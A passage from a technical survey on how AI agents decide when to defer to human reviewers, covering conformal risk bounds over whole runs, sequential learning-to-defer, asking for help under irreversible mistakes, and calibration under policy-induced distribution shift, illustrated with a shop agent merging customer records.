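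On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the method reduced the calibration error to 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.436 for rescaled probabilities from the last step. The AUROC rose only from 0.614 for stated confidence to 0.644, so most of the calibration gain probably came from correcting general overconfidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the AUROC rose more, from 0.593 to 0.706. The method did well with only 100 to 400 training runs. But most of the tests involved answering questions, where a wrong step does little harm, and the method needs token probabilities, which aren't available for some commercial models.

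Calibration of this kind improves the estimate but doesn't set a limit on risk. Opoku and Banahene set one by treating each complete run as a single case, with its request, actions, observations and final answer. The actions in a run can depend on each other in any way. Only whole runs have to be exchangeable. The procedure is:

1. While the agent works, software gives each step a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, perhaps because a tool returned an error or a document doesn't support the answer.
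2. An audit later gives each step in the calibration runs a label $Y_j$, which is 1 if the step failed and 0 if it didn't.
3. A formula known as noisy-or combines the scores into one score for the run, and the labels into one label:
$$S = 1-\prod_j(1-S_j), \qquad Y = 1-\prod_j(1-Y_j).$$
4. The system accepts the run if $S$ is at most $\lambda$, and otherwise intervenes. Conformal risk control sets $\lambda$ as it would for single actions, with runs in their place.

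By the theorem, if the calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable, the chance that the system accepts the next run and the run contains a failure is at most $\alpha$. The proof is the same as for single actions, but with a complete run as the unit. A 1% target therefore requires at least 99 complete runs, even if none of them failed. With twenty steps in each run, an auditor has to label 1,980 steps. The union bound doesn't reduce the labeling, because it guarantees 1% for the task by holding each action to 0.05%, which takes 1,999 checked actions.

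Under noisy-or, a run of twenty steps that each score 0.05 gets a score of 0.64, the same as a run with one step at 0.64 and nineteen at zero. So a long routine task can look as risky as a short one with an obvious problem, and the threshold acts partly as a limit on length. The labels combine in the same way, so a run gets a label of 0 if every step does, and the email change and password reset would count as a safe run. The theorem allows any loss between 0 and 1 that never falls as the threshold rises, so a shop could replace this label with an auditor's verdict on the whole exchange.

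Opoku and Banahene also show why checking only the final answer is not enough. Suppose that in 100 runs, the system accepts 2 with a visibly wrong answer and 6 with an answer that looks fine but rests on a wrong tool result. Calibrating a threshold on final answers would give a risk of 2%, when the true risk is 8%.

They tested the method on a scripted agent that searched Wikipedia passages and sometimes called a counting tool, without using a commercial language model. The target was 8%, and they made the tasks harder partway through:

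| Basis of the threshold | Runs accepted with a failure, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 35.5% |
| Request and retrieved passage | 14.5% |
| Whole run, with a fixed threshold | 22.9% |
| Whole run, adjusted for the change in tasks | 5.5% |

The fixed threshold missed the target because the harder runs were no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. The adjusted version met the target by stopping 86.4% of runs. About 40% of the runs it accepted contained a failure, which amounts to 5.5% of all runs. The paper's measure, "accepted-trajectory risk", sounds like selective risk but is defined as joint risk. The test was deliberately severe, with retrieval failing in 91% of the harder tasks, so useful coverage would have been hard to achieve.

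The larger difficulty for an agent that acts is that the final score exists only once the run is over, when a system can still withhold a wrong answer but not a refund the agent has already sent. A shop could pause the agent before any step that would push the running score above $\lambda$. Noisy-or scores never fall as steps are added, so the same runs would finish unattended as when the shop checks only the final score, and the guarantee would still hold for them. However, the guarantee counts a stopped run as zero loss, so a refund sent to the wrong card at step five would not count if the software stopped the agent at step nine.

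The shop could fix this by setting the loss to 1 whenever a harmful step occurs before the agent stops. A higher threshold can only let the agent get further, so this loss never falls as the threshold rises, and the conformal argument still applies. The calibration runs would have to be uninterrupted, perhaps in a simulated shop, so that the shop could work out where each threshold would have stopped them.

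Opoku and Banahene also propose an alarm that accumulates evidence during use and goes off when the total passes $1/\delta$, which is 20 if $\delta$ is 5%. The chance that it ever goes off while risk is acceptable is at most $\delta$. This limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm goes off before a harmful step. The alarm also requires data on realised risk, which a shop often learns only after an audit.

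### Miscoverage and escalation

Sometimes nobody can calibrate the whole run at once, because different suppliers built its stages and each stage has its own guarantee. Li studies this case with a security system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Each stage produces a prediction set, a list of labels that should include the true one at least a stated share of the time, which is "coverage" in the conformal sense. A trajectory is miscovered if the set at any stage omits the true label.

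Li separates miscoverage from escalation. One possible rule is to escalate whenever a set doesn't contain exactly one label. If the traffic is really a denial-of-service attack, a stage could produce any of these:

| Prediction set | Misses the truth | Goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | no | no |
| Denial of service, probe | no | yes |
| Probe | yes | no |
| Empty | yes | yes |

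Only the set with "probe" alone leads to an unattended error. Under this rule, the miscoverage rate is an upper limit on a trajectory's joint risk, but it doesn't show how many cases staff will receive. Li's system averaged 92.7% trajectory coverage against a 90% target, using six language models and two datasets. Li defines the escalation rate but does not calculate it, so the results don't show how much work the system would save.

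The simplest guarantee for the whole trajectory is the union bound, which allows each of two stages 5% if the total limit is 10%. When failures overlap, the true risk is lower:

$$\Pr(\text{any failure}) = p_1 + p_2 - p_{12},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are now the failure rates of the two stages and $p_{12}$ is the chance that both fail. At 5% each and the average correlation that Li measured, about 0.30, the total is 8.3%. To claim that improvement, the shop has to show from audited runs that the failures really do overlap. Both stages fail in about 1.7% of runs, so it would need about 180 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one such case.

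In Li's experiments, directly counting failed trajectories gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the union bound when the audit was large enough, but a looser one when the audit was too small. Combining separate certificates for each stage with a limit on their overlap improved on the union bound by only 0.6% on average. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on observing both stages together.

The overlap came mainly from cases that were hard at both stages. Using different models for the two stages produced about as much correlation as using the same model. An earlier version of the system had much stronger correlation, but only because the second label renamed the first. A shop could make the same mistake by counting an eligibility check and a policy check as separate safeguards when both look up the same rule.

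With three or more stages, knowing exactly how often each stage fails and how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine the chance of any failure. Li gives an example in which each of three stages fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. If no stage fails in 27% of runs, exactly two fail in 69% and all three fail in 4%, the chance of any failure is 73%. If no stage fails in 4% of runs, exactly one fails in 69% and all three fail in 27%, the chance is 96%, although the rates for single stages and pairs are the same. Subtracting the overlap of every pair from the sum of the risks gives 69%, which is too low in both cases. A valid upper limit subtracts the overlaps of only enough pairs to link all the stages without forming a loop. For three stages, that is two pairs, so the limit is $1.5 - 0.54$, or 96%.

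Li also used traffic classifiers trained on one dataset to classify traffic from the other. The classifiers' prediction sets never contained the true label, even where the most probable label was correct in 78% of cases. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, so a rule that escalated empty sets would have sent almost all the traffic to staff.

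## Learning when to ask for help in a sequence of decisions

A shop's agent proposes merging two customer records that seem to describe the same person. There is a 10% chance that they belong to different people. In that case the merge permanently mixes up their orders and addresses, which costs the shop 100 that nobody can recover. The problem first appears weeks later, when one customer's parcel goes to the other's house.

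### Why a one-step rule defers too late

A reviewer decides such cases wrongly 1% of the time, and a review costs 5, including the delay. Acting alone costs 10 on average, while deferring costs $5 + 0.01 \times 100 = 6$, so the agent should defer. But a rule that compares only the losses at the current step assigns a loss of 0 to acting and 5 to deferring, so the agent merges the records. When the first parcel goes astray, the same rule may send the case to a reviewer, who can no longer separate the records, and the shop then pays 100 for the error plus 5 for the review.

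Let $\ell$ be the loss at the current step and $J$ the expected loss over the rest of the task. The full comparison is

$$\text{defer if}\quad c + \mathbb{E}[\ell + J \mid \text{person acts}] < \mathbb{E}[\ell + J \mid \text{agent acts}].$$

A one-step rule leaves out $J$. In the merge example, $\ell$ is zero whoever acts, so acting and deferring differ only in $J$, which is 100 after a wrong merge and 0 after a right one.

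The shop could fix this case by manually setting the stakes of a merge to 100. In general $J$ is harder to write down, because it depends on what the agent and its reviewers do later. Suppose another shop has the same 10% chance of a wrong merge, but can undo a merge for free during the first day, and a wrong merge always produces a visible mismatch within hours. Its agent can merge at once and call the reviewer only if a mismatch appears. That costs 5 in a tenth of cases, or 0.5 on average, so asking before the merge would waste money in this shop, though it is worthwhile in the first.

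### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) presents a deferral rule that accounts for later losses. It considers a hospital that receives a treatment policy trained on patients elsewhere. Regulators may not let the hospital retrain the policy, and nobody can experiment on patients, but the hospital has records of how its own clinicians treated patients and how those patients fared.

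The method adds "defer" to the policy's possible actions. When the deferral rule selects it, the clinician chooses the treatment for that step only, and the method applies the rule again at the next step. At each step, the method compares the outcome if the policy chooses the current treatment with the outcome if the clinician does. In both cases, the rule determines who chooses at every later step. The comparison therefore measures the effect of delaying deferral by one step.

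Let $V_{\text{act}}$ and $V_{\text{defer}}$ be the expected total rewards in the two futures. The rule is

$$\text{defer if}\quad \Pr\big(V_{\text{act}} < V_{\text{defer}} - c\big) > \tau.$$

The cost $c$ sets how much the clinician has to improve the outcome to be worth calling, and Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller value in critical care than for chronic illness. The threshold $\tau$ sets how sure the hospital has to be of that improvement. The uncertainty is about how patients respond to treatment, which the hospital knows only from its records. The computation runs backwards through time:

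1. From the records, estimate a probability distribution over models of how a patient's state changes after each treatment. Do this separately for every time step, because the effect of a drug can change as a virus evolves.
2. Draw a number of models from that distribution.
3. Begin at the last step. For every possible state, work out $V_{\text{act}}$ and $V_{\text{defer}}$ in each model, and count the share of models in which deferring wins by more than $c$.
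4. Defer in the states where that share exceeds $\tau$.
5. Move back one step and repeat, using the decisions already made for the later steps.

The pass then runs again on resampled data to refine the estimates. In the merge example, the pass would start with the misdirected parcel and leave that step to the agent, because a reviewer can't help there. At the step before it, the merge, the expected future loss is 10 if the agent merges and 1 if the reviewer decides. The difference of 9 exceeds the fee of 5, so the rule defers the merge.

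One weakness of the test is that it counts the models in which deferring is better but ignores how much better it is. Suppose the chance of a wrong merge is 4% in 60 of 100 sampled models and 19% in the other 40. The mean chance is 10%, so deferring saves 4 on average. But deferring is better in only 40 of the models, so with $\tau$ at 0.5 the agent merges. A team worried about rare, large losses should set $\tau$ low.

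Joshi and colleagues tested the method in four settings. The first is an artificial world with eight states and fifteen steps, where one state has a reward of −5 and the others a reward of 1. The fixed policy takes actions in three earlier states that make the bad state more likely, so a good rule has to defer before the reward drops. The task is harder because the better of the two actions changes partway through. The second setting is a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which a patient's response to insulin drifts over 24 hours. The other two use records of 32,960 people treated for HIV, and deferring there means switching to a therapy that medical guidelines or collaborating clinicians recommend.

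The table gives the total reward, with the share of steps deferred in brackets. The rewards don't subtract the cost of deferring.

| Method | Artificial world | Diabetes | HIV, first case | HIV, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| The same, judging by immediate reward | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| The same, assuming that responses never change | 5.6 (100%) | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) | 4.3 (32%) |
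| Mozannar and Sontag | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |
| Madras and colleagues | 5.7 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| Policy alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |

Looking ahead helped most with HIV, where the effects of a drug choice take months to appear. In the diabetes simulator, insulin acts quickly, and the version based on immediate reward did about as well as the full method. In all four settings, the combination scored higher than the expert alone, although the margin in the first HIV case was within the error bars.

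The artificial world is a less clean test than it appears. Joshi and colleagues describe the immediate-reward version as deferring only in the bad state, once the damage is done, but in their results it defers at every step and scores about the same as the expert. The difference may arise because the description comes from runs with no deferral cost and the results come from tuned settings. Even so, the results can't show how late a one-step rule defers, because this one defers at every step.

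On the HIV data, drawing only one model instead of many cut the reward from 14.8 to 9.3 in the first case, while on the artificial world and the diabetes simulator the reward hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues also split the uncertainty behind a deferral into a part that more data would reduce and a part that comes from chance in the environment. In the two examples they report, about 1% of the uncertainty was reducible. A clinician who knows that can stop waiting for better data and choose a treatment that steadies the patient.

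An agent that talks to customers is a harder case. The artificial world has 8 states and the diabetes simulator 13, so the method can go through every state at each time step. A conversation has far more possible states, and the shop would need a learned model of how customers and databases respond. The records also have to include what happened after the expert's choices, which approval logs often don't.

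### Switching control between a machine and a person

Joshi and colleagues charge the same fee for every deferral. In practice, a reviewer who has just read a customer's file can decide the next question cheaply, while one who comes to it cold has to read everything first. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, separate these costs. If $j_t$ is whoever controls step $t$, the total cost of a task is

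$$\sum_t \big[\,c_{\text{env}}(t) + c_{\text{control}}(j_t) + c_{\text{switch}}(j_t, j_{t-1})\,\big].$$

The first term is the harm done by the action, the second is a penalty for having that person or machine in control, and the third is a penalty for switching control. Because of the third term, the best choice at each step depends on who was in control at the step before.

Suppose an exchange has three steps left. A person would avoid a loss of 6 at each of the first and third steps, but would do no better than the agent at the second. Each time the person takes over, reading the file adds a loss of 4, and each step they handle adds 1 for their time. Calling them twice avoids a loss of 12 and adds 10. Leaving them in charge for all three steps avoids the same loss and adds 7. The person should therefore keep control through the second step, though no rule that scores each action separately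 would recommend this.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that nobody knows in advance how the person and the machine behave or how the environment responds. Their algorithm estimates all three from experience. Before each episode, it finds the switching policy that would perform best if every uncertain quantity were as favourable as the data allow. This assumption favours options it has rarely tried, so it tries them and learns from the results. Total regret, the shortfall relative to the best switching policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so after a hundred times as many steps the average shortfall per step is about ten times smaller.

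The test used a simulated car on a three-lane road, with ten steps per episode. The penalty was 2 for driving on grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had trained on empty roads. The simulated human made random errors in judging the cells ahead, and drove worse than the machine on empty roads but better in traffic. Over 20,000 episodes, the algorithm learned to leave quiet roads to the machine and give the human control as traffic built up.

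The new algorithm did about as well as a general-purpose learning algorithm with one driver, but clearly better with ten different drivers. It learns how the road behaves separately from how each driver behaves, so it can pool what it learns about the road from all ten. A company with ten reviewers could similarly pool what it learns about customers and payment systems while learning each reviewer's habits separately. However, the simulated drivers never changed their behaviour because of the switching, and Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that real people often do.

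The method also relies on being able to start over after a mistake. The algorithm learns by trying switching policies, including bad ones. This works because a crash carries a penalty of 10 and the next episode begins on an undamaged road. A shop that learned about merging records this way would ruin some of them.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

If an agent can't learn from its own mistakes, it has to learn from someone else's answers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how often it must do so. At each step their agent receives a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any harm that nobody can repair. Multiplying these chances over all $T$ steps gives the chance of getting through without one. Regret is the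 mentor's chance minus the agent's:

$$\text{regret} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, A_t),$$

where $m(x_t)$ is the mentor's action on case $x_t$, $A_t$ is the action taken, and $\mu_t$ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, so everything it learns comes from the mentor.

To connect one case with another, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: if the mentor's action was safe on a similar case, it is nearly as safe on this one. Formally, for some constant $g$,

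$$\big|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))\big| \le g\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Even with this assumption, they prove that in the general problem, any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of cases has regret that approaches 1 in the worst case. Such an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even if its mentor never causes one.

The proof relies on many small risks adding up. Suppose a million cases arrive, each a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The range has 10,000 sections, each with its own right action that reveals nothing about its neighbours. A wrong action carries a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It then acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000. For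 longer runs, the proof lets the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of cases, which makes the chance of avoiding catastrophe approach zero.

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues show that the outlook improves if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that an ordinary learner could learn where mistakes are harmless. They give two versions of this condition, both of which limit how freely policies in the class can assign actions to cases. One measures this limit by the VC dimension and also requires that the cases aren't too tightly clustered. The other uses the stricter Littlestone dimension. A simple class would be "merge if the match score is above some cut-off", where the agent has one number to learn.

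Their algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and follows one drawn at random according to the weights. On a small random share of cases it asks the mentor, and then lowers the weight of the policies that disagreed with the answer.
- Before acting, it looks for a similar earlier case in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If there is none close enough, it asks.

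The first part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how dangerous any one mistake can be. Under these conditions, both the regret and the share of cases on which the agent asks for help go to zero as $T$ grows. The regret here is the total chance of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own, so this guarantee is much stronger than the usual one about average performance.

The proven rates are slow. If $n$ numbers describe each case, the bound on the share of cases referred to the mentor shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many cases when $n = 1$ and more than four trillion times as many when $n = 10$. An agent might need far fewer questions in practice, since these are upper limits, but the bound is too weak to be useful to a shop whose claims differ in dozens of ways.

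Several of the assumptions are also demanding. The mentor answers at once, behaves the same way throughout, and is the standard of comparison, so the guarantee means little if the mentor is careless. The mentor also supplies the action instead of approving one, which avoids the approval task that Anthropic's testers did so badly. Local generalization may fail for the merge itself, because a father and son with the same name and address can have almost identical records, and merging them is still a disaster. Plaut and colleagues prove that the guarantee is impossible if every departure from the mentor's action is certain to be catastrophic, so some assumption of this kind is necessary. It is also unsettled whether the VC condition is enough when an adversary picks each case, as a thief might when repeatedly testing a shop's cut-off.

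In this first model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and it faces the same cases as the mentor would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to an agent whose actions change its later situation, which can never start again, and which also has to earn rewards. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no agent can tell which is which without help.

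The proof connects four problems in sequence. It starts with ordinary learning, where the learner sees the right answer every time, and converts any algorithm for that problem into one that sees answers only when it asks. Adding the rule about unfamiliar cases gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The last step doesn't change the algorithm, because any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much as the mentor when actions have lasting effects. In this last problem, regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes their own choices from then on, so it includes the loss from reaching a worse situation as well as from acting badly in it.

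The average shortfall per step and the rate of asking both go to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. Two earlier results by other researchers assumed a finite number, so that an agent could eventually ask about every one. The new guarantee covers average reward, and again it weakens quickly as situations become more complex. With ten numbers describing each situation, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

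### Do learned policies beat a confidence threshold?

Robotics researchers were building machines that ask for help before language-model agents were common. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a robot learns by imitating a person and requests help in situations that are novel or risky, within a budget for requests. Considering risk as well as novelty lets the robot ask for help in familiar situations where it tends to fail. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists possible next steps, conformal prediction removes the implausible ones, and the robot asks a person if more than one remains. If refunding the kettle and refunding the toaster both remained on its list, a refund agent built this way would ask the customer.

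A model's confidence can be misleading in unfamiliar situations. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained networks to either name a handwritten digit for a reward of 1 or ask for help for a guaranteed 0.25. They then showed the networks pictures of clothes, where asking is always the better choice. A standard network asked less than 2% of the time. A more cautious policy, chosen to do well under the worst of 20 networks trained on the same data, asked 29% of the time when it had to suit all the clothing pictures at once, and 89% when it was optimised for one picture at a time. It almost never asked about real digits. Each picture was a separate decision, so the experiment did not test when to ask in a sequence.

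*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of methods for sequences of decisions. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. A novice that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones, and at every step a rule decides whether the novice or a simulated expert controls the next action. Unlike in KnowNo, the rule can also return control to the novice. Each step under the expert reduces the reward by a fraction of the average reward per step, and the final score combines results across a range of fractions.

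Choosing a threshold is difficult because the rule must be set before it is used with the expert. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation on the training tasks. They train a deliberately weak version of the novice, use the full novice as the expert, and pick the threshold that works best for that pair. Methods that used this simulation performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. A shop could do something similar by pairing an older, weaker model with its current one before involving any staff.

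The comparison covered 23 methods, and none was best in more than 3 environments. Thresholds on the novice's confidence clearly beat a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 environments. But asking at random, at a rate tuned in rehearsal, surprisingly outperformed more sophisticated methods in several environments. So a confidence threshold is not a safe default either, at least for agents of this kind.

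To estimate how much better a deferral rule could be, Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy with access to the real expert and the real test tasks. It did substantially better than the other methods in 10 of the 19 environments. Giving those methods their best possible threshold barely helped in most environments. Their main limitation was that they applied one cut-off to one score, which can't express where help is useful. The trained policy also did better in 15 environments when its inputs included the raw scene as well as the novice's internal signals, which suggests that the novice's own uncertainty leaves out much of what matters for deciding when to ask.

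That policy had experience no new agent would have, so its performance is an upper bound that a shop could not expect on the first day. The simulated experts were also competent and tireless, and every request carried the same penalty. Where a model's uncertainty does track its errors, a plain threshold can work well, as Piatrashyn and colleagues found. The case for a learned policy is strongest when losses appear long after the decision, as in the HIV data, and the shop has enough records of its own reviewers to train on. Until it has those records, the shop could keep the threshold and set the stakes of permanent actions by hand.

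### Training language models to ask

Developers have begun to train the decision to defer into language models themselves. *PACT* (2026) does this for a robot that assists a person over many tasks. Its training data mark each moment with $e = 1$ if going ahead without asking would lead to a wrong decision further on, and $e = 0$ otherwise. The model then minimises

$$c_{\text{err}}\, e\, P(\text{don't ask}) + c_{\text{ask}}\, P(\text{ask}),$$

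and when in use the robot asks if $P(\text{ask})$ exceeds $c_{\text{ask}}/c_{\text{err}}$.

The label accounts for what happens later, as the merge example requires. The threshold is harder to justify. If asking costs 1, an error costs 10, and the chance of an error is 5%, the expected loss is $0.5 + 0.5\,P(\text{ask})$, which is lowest when $P(\text{ask})$ is zero. When the chance of an error is above 10%, the loss is lowest when $P(\text{ask})$ is one. The loss already includes the costs, so $P(\text{ask})$ represents a decision, not an estimate of the error rate. If a partly trained model outputs 0.2 in the first case, it favors not asking, but the robot asks because 0.2 is above the threshold of 0.1. A threshold of one half would fit the loss better, or the developers could train the model to predict errors and apply the cost ratio afterwards.

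Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, use reinforcement learning to train a group of language-model agents that work on the same problem over several rounds. In each round, an agent endorses another agent's answer, writes a new one, or defers to a human expert. The reward is the correctness of the resulting answer, minus a small penalty for writing a new answer or a larger penalty for deferring. Training makes an action more likely when its reward is above the average for the three actions.

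Suppose a right answer earns 1, a new attempt carries a penalty of 0.05 and deferring carries a penalty of 0.2. If the other agents' answers are wrong and a new attempt would succeed, the rewards are 0 for using one of those answers, 0.95 for a new attempt and 0.8 for deferring. The average is 0.58, so training makes the agent much more likely to try again and slightly more likely to defer. If a new attempt would also fail, its reward drops to −0.05, and training makes the agent much more likely to defer. The expert's answers also become training examples, so that the agents can learn to solve similar problems without help.

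They report that their system consistently beat other multi-agent systems on mathematics and general problem-solving. Part of any lead over fully autonomous systems should come simply from having an expert to ask. The reward scores each action by the answer it produces in that round, so it is a one-step rule like the one that merged the two records. This does little harm in a mathematics problem, where the agents can replace a wrong answer in the next round.

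Trinh and colleagues instead reward individual questions, which gives the model feedback long before the task ends. They argue that ordinary training, which rewards finished tasks and answers that people prefer, does not penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. But their reward depends on knowing which information they removed from each task, and a shop has no list of what a real customer left out.

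Training an agent to defer a merge would need a reward that arrives when the parcel goes astray, perhaps hundreds of steps later. The agent would also need many wrong merges to learn from. The shop would have to make these in a simulated copy of its database, so the agent would learn the habits of simulated reviewers.

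## How a deferral rule changes the situations it meets

Suppose a shop sets its threshold from a month of logs in which staff checked every step the agent took. If the agent reserved the wrong coat, an employee corrected the reservation before the agent went on. The shop then switches to the deferral rule, and staff see only the actions the agent defers. When the agent reserves the wrong coat without deferring, it continues from a state that the logs rarely contained.

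Suppose 1% of the actions the rule executes are wrong in ordinary states and 8% in unusual ones. In the logs, unusual states made up 10% of cases, so the error rate among executed actions was $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 1.7\%$, well below the shop's limit of 3%. After the switch, unusual states make up 40% of cases and the error rate rises to 3.8%, which exceeds the limit even though the agent is no worse in either kind of state and the threshold hasn't changed.

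When staff stop checking every step, the share of unusual states can quadruple even if the agent gets into them no more often, because it recovers from them more slowly. Suppose one in ten actions taken in an ordinary state leads to an unusual one. With staff checking every step, a task in an unusual state has a 90% chance of returning to normal at the next action, so the long-run share is $0.1/(0.1+0.9)$, or 10%. If the agent alone has a 15% chance of recovering at each action, the share is $0.1/(0.1+0.15)$, or 40%.

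This is policy-induced shift, a change in the cases a rule meets caused by using the rule. It also distorts tests on recorded data. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, notes that small errors can compound and lead an agent to states that the recordings rarely contain. The agent's score on the recordings may then improve while its live performance stagnates or falls.

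Guarantees for single actions assume that old and new actions are exchangeable. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), that assumption can fail when the state drifts within a task. Calibrating on whole tasks doesn't avoid the problem, because a task in which staff corrected every step is not exchangeable with one in which they didn't.

### Three causes of shift

Reweighting old cases can correct for a covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the chance of an error on any given case stays the same. Whether a shift is of this kind depends on its cause.

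| Cause | Example | Chance of error on a given case |
|---|---|---|
| The rule changes which states the agent reaches | Nobody corrects a wrong reservation | Unchanged, if the log describes the state fully |
| Developers update the agent | The new version proposes more refunds | Unchanged if the new version only takes familiar actions in different proportions |
| Other people react to the agent | Thieves learn that the agent pays claims under 40 by itself | Changed |

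In the example, a shop that had logged only the risk scores couldn't repair the damage. Suppose ordinary and unusual actions often get the same score, say 0.2. As unusual states become more common, a larger share of the actions with that score turn out wrong. The error rate stays fixed only for a given combination of state and score.

Updating the agent causes a similar problem if the score comes from the agent's own confidence, since the new version may assign 0.2 to different cases. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which calibrates when a robot should abstain, treats its risk score as specific to one control model. When the researchers recalibrated with a second model, most thresholds were within 15% of the originals. An old threshold may therefore be a sensible starting point, but the shop would still need to recalibrate.

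When thieves react to the rule, a claim for 39 looks the same as it did last month, but more of these claims are false. Reweighting last month's claims cannot reveal this change, so the shop needs new verdicts. The same is true when the human reviewer's accuracy drifts, as it does with fatigue.

### Reweighting the old cases

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, work out the weights for a change of policy. If the same action in the same state still has the same consequences, an old case with state $s$ and action $a$ should count

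$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

times. Here $d$ is how often each state comes up and $\pi$ is how often the agent chooses each action in that state. If only the deferral rule has changed, the agent proposes the same actions in the same states, and the second factor is 1.

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 actions that the rule would execute: 900 in ordinary states, of which 9 are wrong, and 100 in unusual states, of which 8 are wrong. Unusual states are now four times as common, so each unusual case gets a weight of 4 and each ordinary case a weight of 2/3. The weighted number of errors is $6 + 32 = 38$ in 1,000, so the shop gets the correct rate, 3.8%, without checking any new refunds.

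Weighting the sample reduces precision, because 100 cases now carry 40% of the weight. The weighted sample is only as informative as about 500 equally weighted cases. In conformal risk control, if the next action comes from an unusual state, the allowance for it rises from 1 to 4. This raises the minimum number of checked cases for a 1% limit from 99 to 396.

The shop can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell recent cases from old ones, using equal numbers of each, and taking the odds that a case is recent as its weight. An unusual case has an 80% chance of being recent, so its odds are 4 to 1 and its weight is 4. This requires no verdicts on the recent cases, so the shop can adjust its threshold before the first audits arrive.

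Mittal and Gupta tested this on a world model, which predicts the result of an action. Theirs predicted the next camera image of a robot arm, and they gave each prediction a margin of error meant to contain the truth 90% of the time. They then resampled 192 recorded movements so that calibration used mostly small movements and the test used mostly large ones, which the model predicts less well. With the strongest shift, the margins contained the truth only 55.0% of the time. Weights from a classifier brought this back up to 90.9%.

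By then the 500 calibration cases had an effective sample size of only 73. Capping the weights at 5 raised that to 125 but lowered the success rate to 83.8%, because the capped weights did not match the mix of movements in the test. The experiment also favored the classifier, because the shift depended on a single measured quantity in exactly the form the classifier assumed. A shop would have to discover which features of a conversation had become more common.

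Weighting the logged data can't help with a state that never appears in it. A shop can reduce the risk of meeting such a state by calibrating on a wider range of situations than it expects, as *BOKBO* recommends. In that paper's tests, the median share of executed steps that broke a safety rule stayed within the 5% limit under four mild shifts. When one test setting went just beyond the calibrated range, from 0.20 to 0.21, the share was 5.4%, and at 0.30 it was 11.2%. Because the share rose gradually past the limit, a shop that monitors its error rate might notice in time.

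Thresholds sometimes hold up fairly well when the environment shifts. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) set abstention thresholds for language models with a 10% risk limit and 90% confidence, then tested them in changed environments. Depending on the model and the rule, the risk exceeded the limit in 3 to 6 of 27 tests, while the stated confidence allows for at most about 3. However, those shifts came from the test environments, not from the effects of the abstention rule.

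### Recalibrating until the threshold settles

The shop needs to know the new mix of states to set the rule, but it can't observe that mix until it uses the rule. It could alternate between using the rule and recalibrating it. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest a warm-up run for their household agent, with deferral switched on, that adjusts the threshold until the average number of deferrals reaches its target. This would control the workload but wouldn't limit the error rate.

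Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply the idea to vehicles that predict each other's paths and keep a safety margin. Each vehicle's margin affects how the others drive, which in turn changes the prediction errors used to set the margin. Their procedure is:

1. Drive with the current margin and record what every vehicle does.
2. Calculate the margin that these recordings call for.
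3. Move most of the way from the old margin to the new one.
4. Repeat until the margin barely changes.

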